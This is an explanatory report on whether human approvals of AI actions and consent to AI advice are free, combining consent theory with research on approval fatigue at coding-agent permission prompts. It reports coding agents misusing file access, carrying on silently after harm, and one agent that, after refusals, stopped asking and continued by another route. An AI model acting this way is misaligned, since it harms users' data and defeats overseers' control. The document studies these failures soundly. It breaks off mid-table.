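# Whether human approvals of AI actions and user consent to AI advice are free

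## What makes an approval or a consent free

Many organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) require a person to say yes before a system's output, such as a refund, a bank transfer or a change to a database, takes effect. Engineers and lawyers call this arrangement a human in the loop. An overseer is the person whose job is to approve, change or refuse what the system proposes. An approval is the overseer's yes to one action or recommendation that would not take effect without it. Away from work, people also ask AI systems for advice about their health, money, legal troubles and relationships. They give consent to AI advice when they agree to use an AI adviser, or to act on a particular piece of its advice.

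An approval should stop bad actions and make a particular person answerable for the actions that go ahead. Consent to advice should make what follows the person's own choice. A yes serves neither purpose very well if the person could not have refused or never looked at what they were agreeing to. Philosophers studied what undermines consent long before AI systems were common, mostly in the cases of patients, research volunteers and workers, and much of what they found applies here too.

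Marta, an invented clerk in a city council's payments office, approves or rejects the proposals of an AI system that reads benefit claims and recommends paying or withholding. Ordinarily, she reads the papers, agrees with the proposal and approves it. She might also approve it after her manager warns that she will lose her job if she rejects one more, or, without any threat, when the queue leaves her eight seconds for each claim. A colleague who wants the claim paid might have doctored the summary on her screen to omit a change of bank account the day before. Or, with nobody pressing or deceiving her, she might have stopped opening the papers after a year of sound proposals. In all five cases, the council's log would show the same entry, recording her approval, her name and the time.

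### What the person agrees to

Approving a payment differs from asking an AI adviser whether to consolidate debts, as Marta does in the evening. *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence* (Faden and Beauchamp, 1986) helps to distinguish the two by treating a patient's consent as a kind of authorization. A person who authorizes something uses her own right or power to permit someone else to proceed, and takes on some responsibility for the result. A patient who merely does what the doctor orders has not authorized the treatment, just as a child who submits to a spanking by the school principal has not authorized it. The person must also know that she is authorizing. If Marta believes that the button only confirms receipt of a proposal, clicking it is not an authorization, even if the log records one.

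Marta's approval of a payment authorizes only that transaction. Her agreement to use the debt adviser is broader, because it lets the system collect details of her finances and frame her options before she knows what it will recommend. When she then follows a recommendation and signs a loan, she is acting herself rather than authorizing someone else to act, and the question is whether she does so autonomously. She may be free at one of these points but not at another. She may choose the adviser gladly and sign the loan under pressure, or use the adviser only because her bank has closed its counter and still weigh every suggestion carefully.

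Faden and Beauchamp also point out that "informed consent" can mean either an autonomous authorization or whatever satisfies an institution's rules, and that people constantly confuse the two. They imagine a nineteen-year-old who, well informed and after long discussion, agrees to give a kidney to her twin sister in a state where the age of consent to surgery is twenty-one. She has autonomously authorized the operation, but her consent has no legal effect. Conversely, when hospital staff speak of "consenting the patient" and mean getting a signature, the signature may satisfy the rules even though the patient never autonomously authorized the treatment. Marta's log entry establishes an approval only in the institutional sense. Courts also apply rules to decide whether consent was "freely given", and their answer can differ from the philosophical one.

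### Intention, understanding and control

Faden and Beauchamp call an act autonomous when the person performs it intentionally, with substantial understanding, and in substantial absence of control by others. Here, "voluntary" describes an act that meets all three conditions. They say "substantial" because understanding and freedom from control come in degrees. Understanding is also different from having received information. A physician about to undergo a familiar procedure can understand it without any disclosure, and an overseer who has no time to read the page of explanation beside the system's proposal gains no understanding from it.

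When Marta is threatened, she fails the condition about control. When she is deceived, she does not understand what she is paying, and her colleague also controls her decision because he deliberately misled her. When she has eight seconds per claim, she clicks on purpose and nobody dictates her answer, but she may not understand enough. The three conditions do not settle whether the pace also controls her, which depends on what would happen if she slowed down.

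The Marta who has stopped reading is harder to classify. Nobody controls her, and she knows that she is not reading. One could say she has made a different decision, to pay whatever the system proposes, and understands that decision well enough. Faden and Beauchamp allow that a patient may autonomously authorize a physician to make all the decisions about her treatment. But that patient hands over decisions about her own body, while Marta hands over decisions about the council's money, and the council put her there to look at each claim. Her blanket approval may be voluntary and still not be the approval her job requires.

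### Threats, offers and the baseline between them

Coercion is getting someone to agree by threatening to make them worse off if they refuse. Whether they would be worse off depends on a point of comparison, which Robert Nozick called the baseline in a 1969 article. Kiener's *Coercion*, an entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traces most of the modern debate to that article. Nozick distinguished what would normally happen from what morality requires to happen. The two coincide for a robber's demand, but they differ in his example of a slave owner who beats his slave every morning for no reason, and who one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave does a certain thing. The proposal is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what the owner owes the slave. Nozick chose as the baseline the course of events that the recipient prefers, so the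 slave counts as threatened.

The same puzzle arises in milder form in offices. Suppose the council cuts a few clerks' hours each quarter, regardless of their work, and the manager promises to spare Marta if she rejects fewer proposals. Compared with what normally happens in the office, he has offered her a favour, but if the arbitrary cuts already wrong the clerks, he has threatened her. Critics objected to Nozick's account of the baselines and to his letting the recipient's preference decide between them. Alan Wertheimer, whose 1987 theory is the best-known successor, recognised several baselines and chose between them according to the claim at issue, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* record.

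On Wertheimer's theory, a proposal coerces someone only if it is wrongful and the person is morally entitled to give in to it. In Kiener's examples of the second condition, a threat to trample someone's flowers does not entitle them to kill, but a threat to cut off their arm may entitle them to damage a car. Telling Marta "Check each claim properly or I will dismiss you" holds her to her duties, so on this view it does not coerce her. "Approve or I will dismiss you" pressures her to abandon them. Under the second condition, the prospect of an unpleasant shift hardly entitles her to approve the system's proposal to withhold a family's rent money.

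Other theorists define coercion without reference to morality. They count both of the manager's statements as coercive, just as they count a police officer's order to drop a gun or be shot. This concept is simpler, but Kiener notes that its defenders often admit they need some value judgement to explain when coercion invalidates consent or excuses a wrong. The choice of definition matters less for AI oversight than one might expect. If Marta would lose her job by refusing, her approval is a weak check on the system whether or not the manager had a right to impose that consequence. His right does matter in deciding who should answer for the result.

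Philosophers also disagree about whether offers can coerce. David Zimmerman held that an offer is coercive when the person making it actively prevents the other from getting something better, for example by offering a badly paid job while stopping the applicant from looking elsewhere. A bank that closes its counter and telephone line and then offers customers an AI adviser comes close to this if its staff served them better. Joel Feinberg went further, holding that an offer can be coercive even if the person making it did nothing to cause the other's situation. In his example, a millionaire offers to pay for the treatment a poor woman's child needs to survive if she sleeps with him.

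*When do nudges undermine voluntary consent?* gives a reason not to measure freedom by how hard it was to say no. Someone who badly needs money for the mortgage may find an offer of a million pounds for their sofa harder to refuse than a threat of a beating. The sale for a million pounds is still valid, but the owner can undo a sale made under the threat, because only the threat is an illegitimate way of controlling the decision. An AI recommendation may also be hard to reject simply because it is good.

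Coercion in the strict sense excludes much ordinary pressure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stipulates that mere disapproval and wheedling do not count as coercion. A manager who sighs whenever Marta rejects something does not coerce her, though he may still change what she does.

### When there is nothing better to choose

Olsaretti (2004), in *Liberty, Desert and the Market*, argues that having options does not ensure that people choose voluntarily, and that even uncoerced choices can fail to be voluntary. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of the book quotes a definition on which a choice is forced if and only if the person makes it because there is no acceptable alternative, by an objective standard. Colburn (2008), in *The Concept of Voluntariness*, retells Olsaretti's main illustration. Daisy lives in a city in the middle of a desert. She is free to leave, but she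 stays because she would die on the way, so she does not stay voluntarily. Wendy lives in a city surrounded by a fence that she cannot cross. She is not free to leave, but she is happy there and the fence is not her reason for staying, so she stays voluntarily.

Olsaretti means something different by "voluntary" than Faden and Beauchamp do. Henden and Bærøe (2015), in *Providing free heroin to addicts participating in research*, compare the two notions and argue that a definition based on controlling influence fits badly when a person's circumstances, and the beliefs they produce, leave only one bearable option. For clarity, this report describes Olsaretti's idea as having an "acceptable alternative", which is an option, other than agreeing, that the person could bear to take.

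Colburn proposes that an option is unacceptable only if it would seriously harm the person, or people whose welfare she treats as her own, and the loss would be so great that no one could reasonably be expected to bear it. Each option is judged on its own, so an excellent option does not make the others unacceptable. By this standard, Marta has an acceptable alternative if she has savings and the next office is hiring, but she may have none if her children would lose their home without her wages.

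Colburn leaves out moral unacceptability because someone who jumps into a pond to save a drowning baby may see no other morally acceptable course, and it would be strange to call the rescue non-voluntary. Olsaretti, in *The Concept of Voluntariness – A Reply*, was not persuaded and would let the moral character of the options count.

She did accept his point about belief. Colburn imagines two bank managers. Hilda opens the safe because she thinks the robber's gun is loaded, but it is empty. Grace thinks the gun is empty and opens the safe because she dislikes her employers, but the gun is loaded. Hilda's act is non-voluntary because she acted on the belief that she had no alternative, even though she had one. Grace had no alternative, but her act is voluntary because she acted for another reason. A clerk who wrongly believes that rejections count against her is in Hilda's position. If a council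 permits rejections but lets its clerks go on believing that they count against them, it has not given the clerks an alternative they can use.

The belief may also be about oneself. Henden and Bærøe suggest that people with a long history of failed treatment may be able to abstain from heroin but not regard abstinence as an option, because they are sure they would fail. They concede that this is hypothetical and that they have no evidence of how people actually make such decisions. Similarly, an overseer who is convinced she could never judge better than the system might not seriously consider rejection an option, even though her reject button works.

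One objection is that consent can be valid even when a person has no acceptable alternative. For example, a patient can validly consent to an operation after her surgeon tells her that she will die within a day without it. *Exploitation in International Paid Surrogacy Arrangements* treats this example as decisive and concludes that a lack of alternatives that does not come from coercion or other misconduct creates no serious problem of consent by itself. *Distinguishing appropriate from inappropriate conditions on research participation* likewise argues that people can choose voluntarily in unwelcome circumstances.

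Henden and Bærøe's version of the definition gives a partial answer, since it does not treat a choice as forced if the person takes an option because she values it highly, whatever else is available. That fits a patient who is glad to have the operation, but it applies less well to a person who turns to a mediocre AI adviser because no clinic will see her. She can still consent, and the company that answers her questions does not coerce her. But her agreement is poor evidence that she trusts the adviser, and a poor reason for leaving her to bear the harm alone if the advice is bad.

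### Influence that goes around reasoning

Bioethicists have usually sorted influence into rational persuasion, coercion and manipulation, but they have used manipulation as the name for everything in between, which does not explain much. *Highway to (Digital) Surveillance* gives a more informative account, based on the state in which the influence leaves a person. Deception makes people act on false beliefs, and manipulation makes them act on preferences that are not authentically their own. Coercion need not do either, since someone who hands a robber her wallet may understand the situation exactly and really prefer her life to her money.

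A second account defines manipulation as influence that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's reasoning, not by giving reasons. The two accounts often agree, but they can differ over framing. A physician who quotes survival rates instead of death rates to steer a patient towards surgery has said nothing false and may have implanted no foreign preference, but she relies on the patient's reaction to the wording. Similarly, a designer who makes the approval button large and green and puts the rejection form three menus down relies on the user's reaction to the layout. The second account counts both as manipulation.

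Defining manipulation by the route an influence takes is also useful for AI, because it lets us ask how a system's output affects a user's reasoning before settling whether the system has intentions of its own. By contrast, according to Kiener, almost all theorists assume that only a person or a group can coerce someone.

Under this definition, a decision can be influenced and still be free. If the system convinces Marta with a sound argument, her judgement is as much her own as if a colleague had made the same argument.

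### Responsibility and effective oversight

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, philosophers who write on moral responsibility, focus on the process that produces an act rather than on the options available. They hold that responsibility requires guidance control, which means that the process must be the agent's own and must respond to reasons. It would register good reasons to act otherwise, and the agent would at least sometimes follow them. The agent need not have been able to do otherwise. Suppose the council's software pays every claim whatever Marta clicks, and she does not know this. If she reads, judges and approves a claim, she guides her approval even though she could not have stopped the payment. In the case where Marta has stopped reading, she approves by a routine that would produce the same click for an obvious forgery. She could recognise a forgery if she looked, but the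 routine does not use that ability.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, apply the literature on responsibility directly to people who supervise AI. They take the main purpose of oversight to be the reduction of risk, and they call an overseer effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

- causal power, the power to make a real difference to the system or its effects;
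- epistemic access, sufficient knowledge of the situation and of what would reduce the risk;
- self-control, the ability to decide for any course of action in the situation and to follow it through;
- fitting intentions, which for an overseer means wanting to reduce risk with due regard for other interests.

An overseer whose stop button is broken has only a pseudo-option. If the button works but pressing it would halt a production line for no reason, she has a real option, though an unattractive one. She lacks self-control when she is badly short of sleep, or when the work is so dull that a normal person could not stay focused on it. An overseer lacks the right intentions when, for instance, he supervises a university admission system and overrides its high rankings of people of colour because he is racist.

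Sterz and colleagues claim that the first three conditions suffice for moral responsibility, so that effectiveness is responsibility plus fitting intentions. The case in which Marta is threatened casts doubt on this. Suppose the system proposes to withhold money from a family, and she knows the family is owed it. Her reject button works and she is thinking clearly, but she approves because she would otherwise lose the wages her children live on. On a plain reading, she has causal power, epistemic access and self-control, and is therefore responsible. On Olsaretti's view, however, people cannot be held responsible for choices they make because they have no acceptable alternative. Kiener likewise describes a kind of coercion that reduces blame.

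The claim can be defended in two ways. Sterz and colleagues say in passing that self-control requires a person to be free in her actions "in a relevant sense", so they could reply that Marta, being threatened, lacks it. This saves the claim, but only by making the whole dispute about which threats count a dispute about self-control. The second defence separates kinds of responsibility. T. M. Scanlon distinguishes attributing an act to someone, as a basis for moral appraisal, from holding them to the burdens that follow from it. The three conditions may be enough for attribution, since Marta did approve and can say why, but it does not follow that she should repay the family. Colburn finds Scanlon's distinction obscure and his treatment of blame inconsistent, and the complaint has some force. Still, without some such distinction we would have to say either that the approval cannot be attributed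 to Marta or that she is fully liable for it, and neither is believable.

Sterz and colleagues also make the three conditions necessary, which creates a problem in the case where Marta no longer reads. She knows too little about the claim in front of her to have epistemic access, so the definition implies that she is not responsible for paying it, even though her ignorance is her own doing. One response is to trace her fault back to when she stopped reading. Colburn, discussing a similar case, treats this as a separate judgment about an earlier omission. This response works if she could have kept reading, but if the job would have dulled anyone's attention, the fault lies largely with whoever designed the job.

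A smaller mismatch is that Sterz and colleagues say they mean self-control as guidance control, but their wording, an ability to decide for any available course of action, describes more than Fischer and Ravizza require.

### Four questions to ask of a yes

**Could the person refuse?** *Justifications for Non-Consensual Medical Intervention* follows Feinberg in separating compulsion, which makes an alternative impossible, from coercion, which leaves it possible but makes its consequences worse. A reject button that changes nothing is a form of compulsion. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) model the AI system as a computation that consults a person at certain points. They call a consultation a "real query" only if the computation can branch there and end in more than one output, and halting the process does not count as an output. A driver who can only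 take or leave a single suggested route is doing "trivial monitoring", while one who picks among several routes takes an "endpoint action". This test is too strict for approvals, since the council employs Marta to stop wrong payments, and Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that the power to stop a system may be crucial for safety. But their reasoning does help identify an approval as empty when the clerk rejects a payment and the system sends it out by another path.

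A person may stand to lose something by refusing because of a manager's threat, a bank's decision to close its counter, or poverty that nobody involved caused. Hilda and Grace show the need to check both what the person would really have lost by refusing and what they believed they would lose.

**Did they consider it?** This question covers understanding, epistemic access and responsiveness to reasons. The decision can be quick, provided a reason to refuse would have registered with the person. Sterz and colleagues, for example, count it as a real decision when someone sees that a robot is about to injure a worker and instantly hits the stop button.

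**Was their judgement their own?** Deception and manipulation can undermine a person's judgement even when they have thought about the decision at length. Automation bias can do the same without anyone intending it. This is the tendency to accept an automated system's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement.

A yes can pass one of these tests and fail another. Marta may have read every page but said yes because she was threatened, or she may have said yes without reading when she was free to refuse without penalty.

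### Free approvals that are wrong, forced ones that are right

None of the four questions is about whether the decision was correct. Marta may read a forged claim slowly, under no pressure, and approve it because the forgery is excellent. If she takes a bribe, her approval is voluntary and she is fully responsible for it, but her oversight is worthless. Conversely, the manager may threaten her into approving a payment that the council owes. If she has read the claim and would have approved it anyway, her approval even counts as voluntary on Colburn's version of Olsaretti's definition, because she did not act only to escape the threat.

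Some invented figures show why the difference matters. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 proposed payments are wrong. A clerk who approves all of them, from fear or habit, is right 980 times, but her approval leaves the chance that a payment is wrong at 2 per cent. A careful clerk who decides freely may still miss half of the errors. If she rejects nothing sound, she approves 990 payments, of which 10 are wrong, so a payment she approves has about a 1 per cent chance of being wrong.

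Pressure does not always favour approval. A manager who threatens to dismiss clerks for missing forgeries may well get more forgeries caught. But if he threatens them for rejecting proposals, he gets approvals that they would also have given to forged claims.

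## How repeated requests turn approval into habit

After a year of sound proposals, a clerk may start approving them without opening the papers, even though no one has threatened him. The best evidence about this kind of approval comes from software development, where programmers now hand work to coding agents, AI systems that edit files and run commands on the programmer's own computer. Some programmers answer an agent's requests for approval all day, and the software can record every answer.

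### How a permission prompt works

A coding agent consists of a language model and a program around it, called a harness. The developer describes a task, and the model proposes a first step, such as reading a file or running a test. The harness carries out the step and returns the result to the model, which proposes the next one. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) notes that a session may include hundreds of these rounds, and that the agent works with the user's own privileges, so it can delete anything the user could delete.

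A permission prompt is a message in which an AI agent asks its user to allow or deny one action. It appears after the model proposes the action and before the harness carries it out. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked by default before running commands or modifying files, according to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Users can often also choose to allow an action and not be asked again about similar ones. This creates a standing permission, a rule set in advance that allows a whole class of AI actions, forbids it, or requires the agent to ask the user each time. Users can also switch the prompts off.

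After a refusal, the agent may look for another way to finish the task. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed a developer who had refused several requests in a row. The agent then stopped asking and carried on, and the developer could not tell whether its new approach respected the limits the refusals were meant to set. Approving takes one keystroke and lets the work continue, whereas refusing may lead to an explanation, another prompt or this kind of doubt.

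### What repetition and rarity do to attention

Habituation means responding less to something that keeps happening without consequence. At the first prompt of a session, a developer may stop, read the command and think about what it would do. The fiftieth prompt appears in the same place and looks much like the forty-nine the developer has already allowed. By then, the developer may press the approval key as soon as the box appears. Approval fatigue is the decline in attention as a person answers more approval requests. One developer whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed had worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept resembling each other, and "after that, I stopped caring", the developer said.

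Designers of security software faced this problem long before coding agents existed. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) summarises the older research. Few phone users paid attention to or understood the permission screens they saw when installing an app. People also accepted consent dialogs without weighing them when the dialogs looked like familiar boilerplate, and the effect of a browser warning depended strongly on its design.

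People who review AI-written code also appear to approve more of it, and comment less, as the months pass. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) from coding agents. A reviewer can approve a pull request, comment on it or send it back. The approval rate rose from 30.1 per cent in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8 per cent in the later half. Comments per review fell by 22 per cent from the first tenth of the reviewers' histories to the last. Approval of human-written code in the same projects did not rise over the period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient towards everyone.

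Yu and colleagues think that habituation under a growing workload best explains this pattern, but they had no measure of code quality. If the agents improved, reviewers were right to approve more often. The fall in comments does not prove habituation either, because reviewers usually have less to say about a change they approve than about one they want rewritten. And although 52 per cent of the reviewers became more approving, 28 per cent became less so.

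People are also more likely to miss something when it rarely appears. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have studied it mainly in visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-ray images of baggage. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the classic experiment, in which Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of images containing a target from 50 to 1 per cent. The share of targets missed rose from 7 to 30 per cent.

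*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual explanation of this effect, which comes from signal detection theory. The theory separates an observer's sensitivity (how well they can tell a target from its surroundings) from their criterion (how much evidence they require before reporting one). Studies consistently find that the rarity of targets mainly affects the criterion. Professional baggage screeners and radiologists show much the same pattern as novices.

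Part of that shift is reasonable. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad and half of the images contain a target, an observer should report one as soon as the evidence favours it. If only one image in a hundred contains a target, the observer should report one only when the evidence is at least 99 times as likely with a target present as without one. But the two errors are rarely equally bad. Letting an agent delete a database does far more harm than pausing over a harmless command, so a criterion that treats the errors alike requires far too much evidence before stopping a command.

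*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation, based on an experiment with 60 participants whose targets appeared in either 10 or 50 per cent of trials. The difference matters for whether an approval is free, because someone who requires stronger evidence because targets are rare can still notice a strong reason to refuse, while someone whose mind has wandered may not notice any reason.

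Feedback can make the effect worse. According to Caruso and colleagues, observers who keep learning that they were right to report nothing become more reluctant to report anything, and in some tasks the effect appears only when they get such feedback. Developers get a rough version of this feedback whenever they approve a command and nothing visibly breaks. But a prompt is text, and developers can usually take as long as they like to read it, so we cannot use the visual-search figures to estimate how many dangerous commands they would miss.

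### Prompts that show a command but not its effect

A developer who reads every prompt may still not learn what they are approving. A prompt to run a project's set-up script may show only the script's name, but approving it authorizes everything in the script. Zhong and colleagues found this problem when they analyzed 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, about coding agents that misused their access to files. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness without demonstrated harm.

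User review contributed to 105 of the 290 cases. In 80 of them the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompts were uninformative; some cases had both problems. Zhong and colleagues say that users who switch prompts off accept the risk because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of them per session. These users do not approve actions in the sense used here, since they never say yes to a particular action.

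Users also could not rely on the agent to tell them when something had gone wrong. In 68 per cent of the incident and attack reports that described the agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had happened. Of the reports that made clear whether the user could recover, 40 per cent involved total or partial permanent loss. These percentages don't measure how often prompts fail, because they cover only published cases, and people are more likely to publish a disaster than a prompt that worked. The user was often only one of several safeguards that failed, as the model contributed to 168 cases and the harness to 218.

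An approval prompt can describe the next step clearly but leave out the reason it is wrong. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals. The agent later asks to send a file to the auditor, whom the user has approved as a recipient. The prompt gives only the file's name, but the file contains the raw invoices because of something the agent did several steps earlier.

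Hossain and colleagues tested how much the missing information matters by assigning 80 volunteers to four versions of an approval screen. Each volunteer judged six harmless and six unsafe requests.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
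| The exact action, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Volunteers approved 55 per cent of the unsafe requests on the screen that showed the least information, because they lacked the facts. Long repetition and the rarity of unsafe requests do not explain this result, since each volunteer made only twelve decisions after two for practice, and half of the requests were unsafe. The groups were small and the analysis was exploratory, and the difference between the last two screens could be due to chance.

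But better information took longer to read, and the volunteers found it more demanding. At 33 seconds each, 300 prompts would take two and three-quarter hours. A screen that helps someone judge twelve requests could therefore tire them sooner than a less detailed one when there are hundreds.

### One dangerous command in each session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports the largest test of attention to permission prompts. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew it as a coding study and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt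 never ran anything dangerous.

Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

Approval fatigue would produce such a fall, but fatigue within the session cannot explain why about 83 per cent approved the command early on. The testers may have brought the habit from their daily work, not understood the command, or assumed that nothing in a test environment could do harm. The fall could also have more than one cause. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures compare different people. Anthropic does not explain how the experimenters chose when to make the swap. If testers who answered quickly reached 50 prompts more often, the late group would contain more people who were careless from the start.

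The testers also had no code of their own to lose, which may have made them less careful than in ordinary work. But people who know that someone is evaluating them often take more care than usual. We cannot tell from the trial which influence was stronger, so 13.6 per cent is an uncertain guide to how many developers would refuse such a command in their own projects.

Anthropic published the trial to defend replacing most prompts in Claude Code with an automated check, and a low refusal rate supported its case. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the independent developer Willison (2026) accepts that repeated confirmation does not produce safe behaviour, but asks for more independent verification of the company's claims about defending against malicious instructions.

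Anthropic also reports that its customers approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, compared with 93 per cent in its earlier account. Such a figure alone is little evidence of how much attention customers pay, because if 97 per cent of requests deserve approval, a careful reader will approve 97 per cent of them too. The trial, unlike the usage figures, includes a request that plainly deserved refusal.

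Many users have reduced the number of prompts they see. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off. In June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a standing permission for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. Many of these permissions were broad enough to allow almost anything. At some time, 62 per cent of users had switched the prompts off or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands.

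By contrast, users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval before it starts work. Someone who approves forty commands without much thought may still be willing to object to a plan.

### Fatigue and deadlines in developers' own words

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and 20.6 per cent said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The respondents were volunteers describing themselves, and Salerno and colleagues suspect that the true share who have become less careful is higher.

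Three developers who were interviewed had different habits, but all described so many requests that it was hard to keep paying attention. One, who reads each request before deciding, called the work "exhausting". Another said that having to click every ten seconds defeats the purpose of a tool that should save time. A third could not get through all the requests.

Deadlines made it harder still. One developer described having three hours to deliver something and deciding, "I'm not going to read anything." They would let the agent generate the code, test it and ship it if it worked. Another often approved requests without much thought when rushing to finish. Neither said a manager had told them to approve. They could still refuse, but the deadline left them little time to do so, much as a long queue does for Marta.

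Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and delivery pressure and should not count as preferences. Other answers in the survey support this, with 22.4 per cent of respondents refusing blanket permission and wanting the agent to ask each time. In an earlier experiment by Yan, participants who could set rules in advance mostly chose to be asked. People can want a say in what an agent does but be unable to give each request enough attention.

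### Is it rational to stop reading?

One objection is that these approvals are fine. Nobody forces developers to click through prompts. Most actions are harmless and reading takes time, so a sensible person focuses on other things, which economists call rational inattention. On this view, a developer who stops reading prompts has freely chosen how to use their time, like a driver who does not inspect the brakes before every trip.

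Reading an approval prompt is worthwhile when *p* × *q* × *L* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the chance that the requested action is harmful, *q* is the chance that reading the prompt would reveal the harm, *L* is the time lost if the harmful action goes ahead, and *c* is the time it takes to read the prompt. Suppose that one action in 1,000 is harmful, that reading reveals half of the harmful ones, and that it takes ten seconds. Reading is then worthwhile only if the loss would exceed 20,000 seconds, or about five and a half hours of work. A developer who can restore a file in a minute should skip the prompt, but one who might lose the only copy of a customer database should read it. Reading is less worthwhile when prompts reveal less, because *q* is lower.

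Some of the evidence fits this account. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6 per cent said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and that users do so in over 40 per cent after 750 sessions. Meanwhile, the share of turns in which they interrupt the agent rises from 5 to about 9 per cent. Anthropic takes this to mean that experienced users supervise by watching for trouble instead of approving each step. It also estimates that only 0.8 per cent of the actions taken through its public programming interface appear irreversible.

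The Decoder, a technology news site, was more sceptical, concluding from the same study that experienced users do not intervene much more often. The reasons for interrupting also weaken Anthropic's reading, because many concern the quality or speed of the work. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent), followed by the agent being slow, hanging or doing too much (17 per cent). Interrupting is also too late if the command has already deleted the file.

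The higher rejection rate for plans gives the objection more support, because it shows that the same product's users do refuse some things. But a plan, unlike a permission prompt, describes the work in terms the developer can assess, and there are far fewer plans than commands. A developer may also reject a harmless plan because they want the feature built differently. The 39 per cent rate shows that users engage with decisions about the direction of the work, but not that they have judged the commands well enough to know which ones they can safely ignore.

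The trial is harder to reconcile with the objection. Rational inattention may justify skipping a close reading, but these commands were clearly dangerous, and a glance takes very little effort. A run of fifty harmless prompts is only weak evidence that the next will be harmless, so it does little to justify reduced attention later in a session. Even if 6 per cent of requests were harmful, such a run would still occur about one time in twenty. A better defence of the objection is that testers had little to lose in a test environment, which makes *L* close to zero, and the trial cannot rule this out.

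Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review. Overall, 64 per cent said they often did so for at least one type. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, the figure was 61 per cent, not reliably different from the 67 per cent among other developers. Developers who review code carefully do not seem to extend that care to commands, although a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code.

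Wu and colleagues found that developers who knew more about the dangers of agents tended to review their actions less closely. Of those who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70 per cent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of the others. The gap remained after adjustment for how long and how often they had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported more approvals without close review for six of the seven types of action. Developers who gave agents more autonomy did not compensate with more safeguards.

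These associations come from self-reports by a convenience sample, and the pattern is not uniform. The developers were least likely to wave through requests to read passwords and other sensitive files (21 per cent) and most likely to wave through access to the internet and outside tools (36 per cent), so they evidently do respond to the kind of action. But their inattention was more common where a failure could injure someone, which would be strange if it were a well-judged response to risk.

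The objection works best for a developer who switches off the prompts in a hobby project with good backups. That developer has openly given a standing permission, understands what it covers and bears the loss if something goes wrong. A developer who instead clicks through the prompts leaves a record of hundreds of approvals for actions that nobody considered. The trial suggests that many people who approve by routine, like Marta once she stopped reading, would do so even when there was reason to refuse.

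The calculation also changes when somebody else bears the loss. Of the people Wu and colleagues surveyed, 49.3 per cent worked on projects with sensitive data and 38.4 per cent on systems already in use. A developer with a deadline may save an hour by approving requests without reading them, while customers bear most of the risk. The developer's choice may be rational and even voluntary, but the customers did not make it, and the approval gives them little protection.

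Treating the clicks as free choices can also affect whether the user is asked again. Some proposed permission systems learn from a user's past answers when to stop asking. Salerno and colleagues warn that such a system could mistake fatigue for a preference and turn a week of hurried clicking into a standing permission that the developer never meant to give.

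## Targets, discipline and blame for refusing the AI

Marta's council can give her a working reject button and still make her reluctant to use it, by making refusal harder or riskier for her than approval. It can allow so little time per claim that she misses her quota whenever she stops to investigate. It can set a target for how often clerks agree with the system, so that every override (a decision that departs from the AI's recommendation) counts against her. It can require a supervisor's signature for overrides but not for approvals. It can also discipline her for overrides that turn out to be wrong but not for wrong approvals.

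### When refusing is worth the trouble

Suppose Marta has read a claim and thinks there is a chance *p* that the system's proposal is bad. Let *B* be her personal loss if she approves a bad proposal and *D* her loss if she refuses a good one. Let *t* be what refusing costs her whether or not she is right, such as time, paperwork and an awkward conversation. On average, approving costs her *pB*, and refusing costs her (1 − *p*)*D* + *t*. Refusing is therefore cheaper for her only if

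*p* > (*D* + *t*) / (*B* + *D*).

Some invented figures show how far an employer can move this threshold.

| Marta's situation | *B* | *D* | *t* | She refuses only if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
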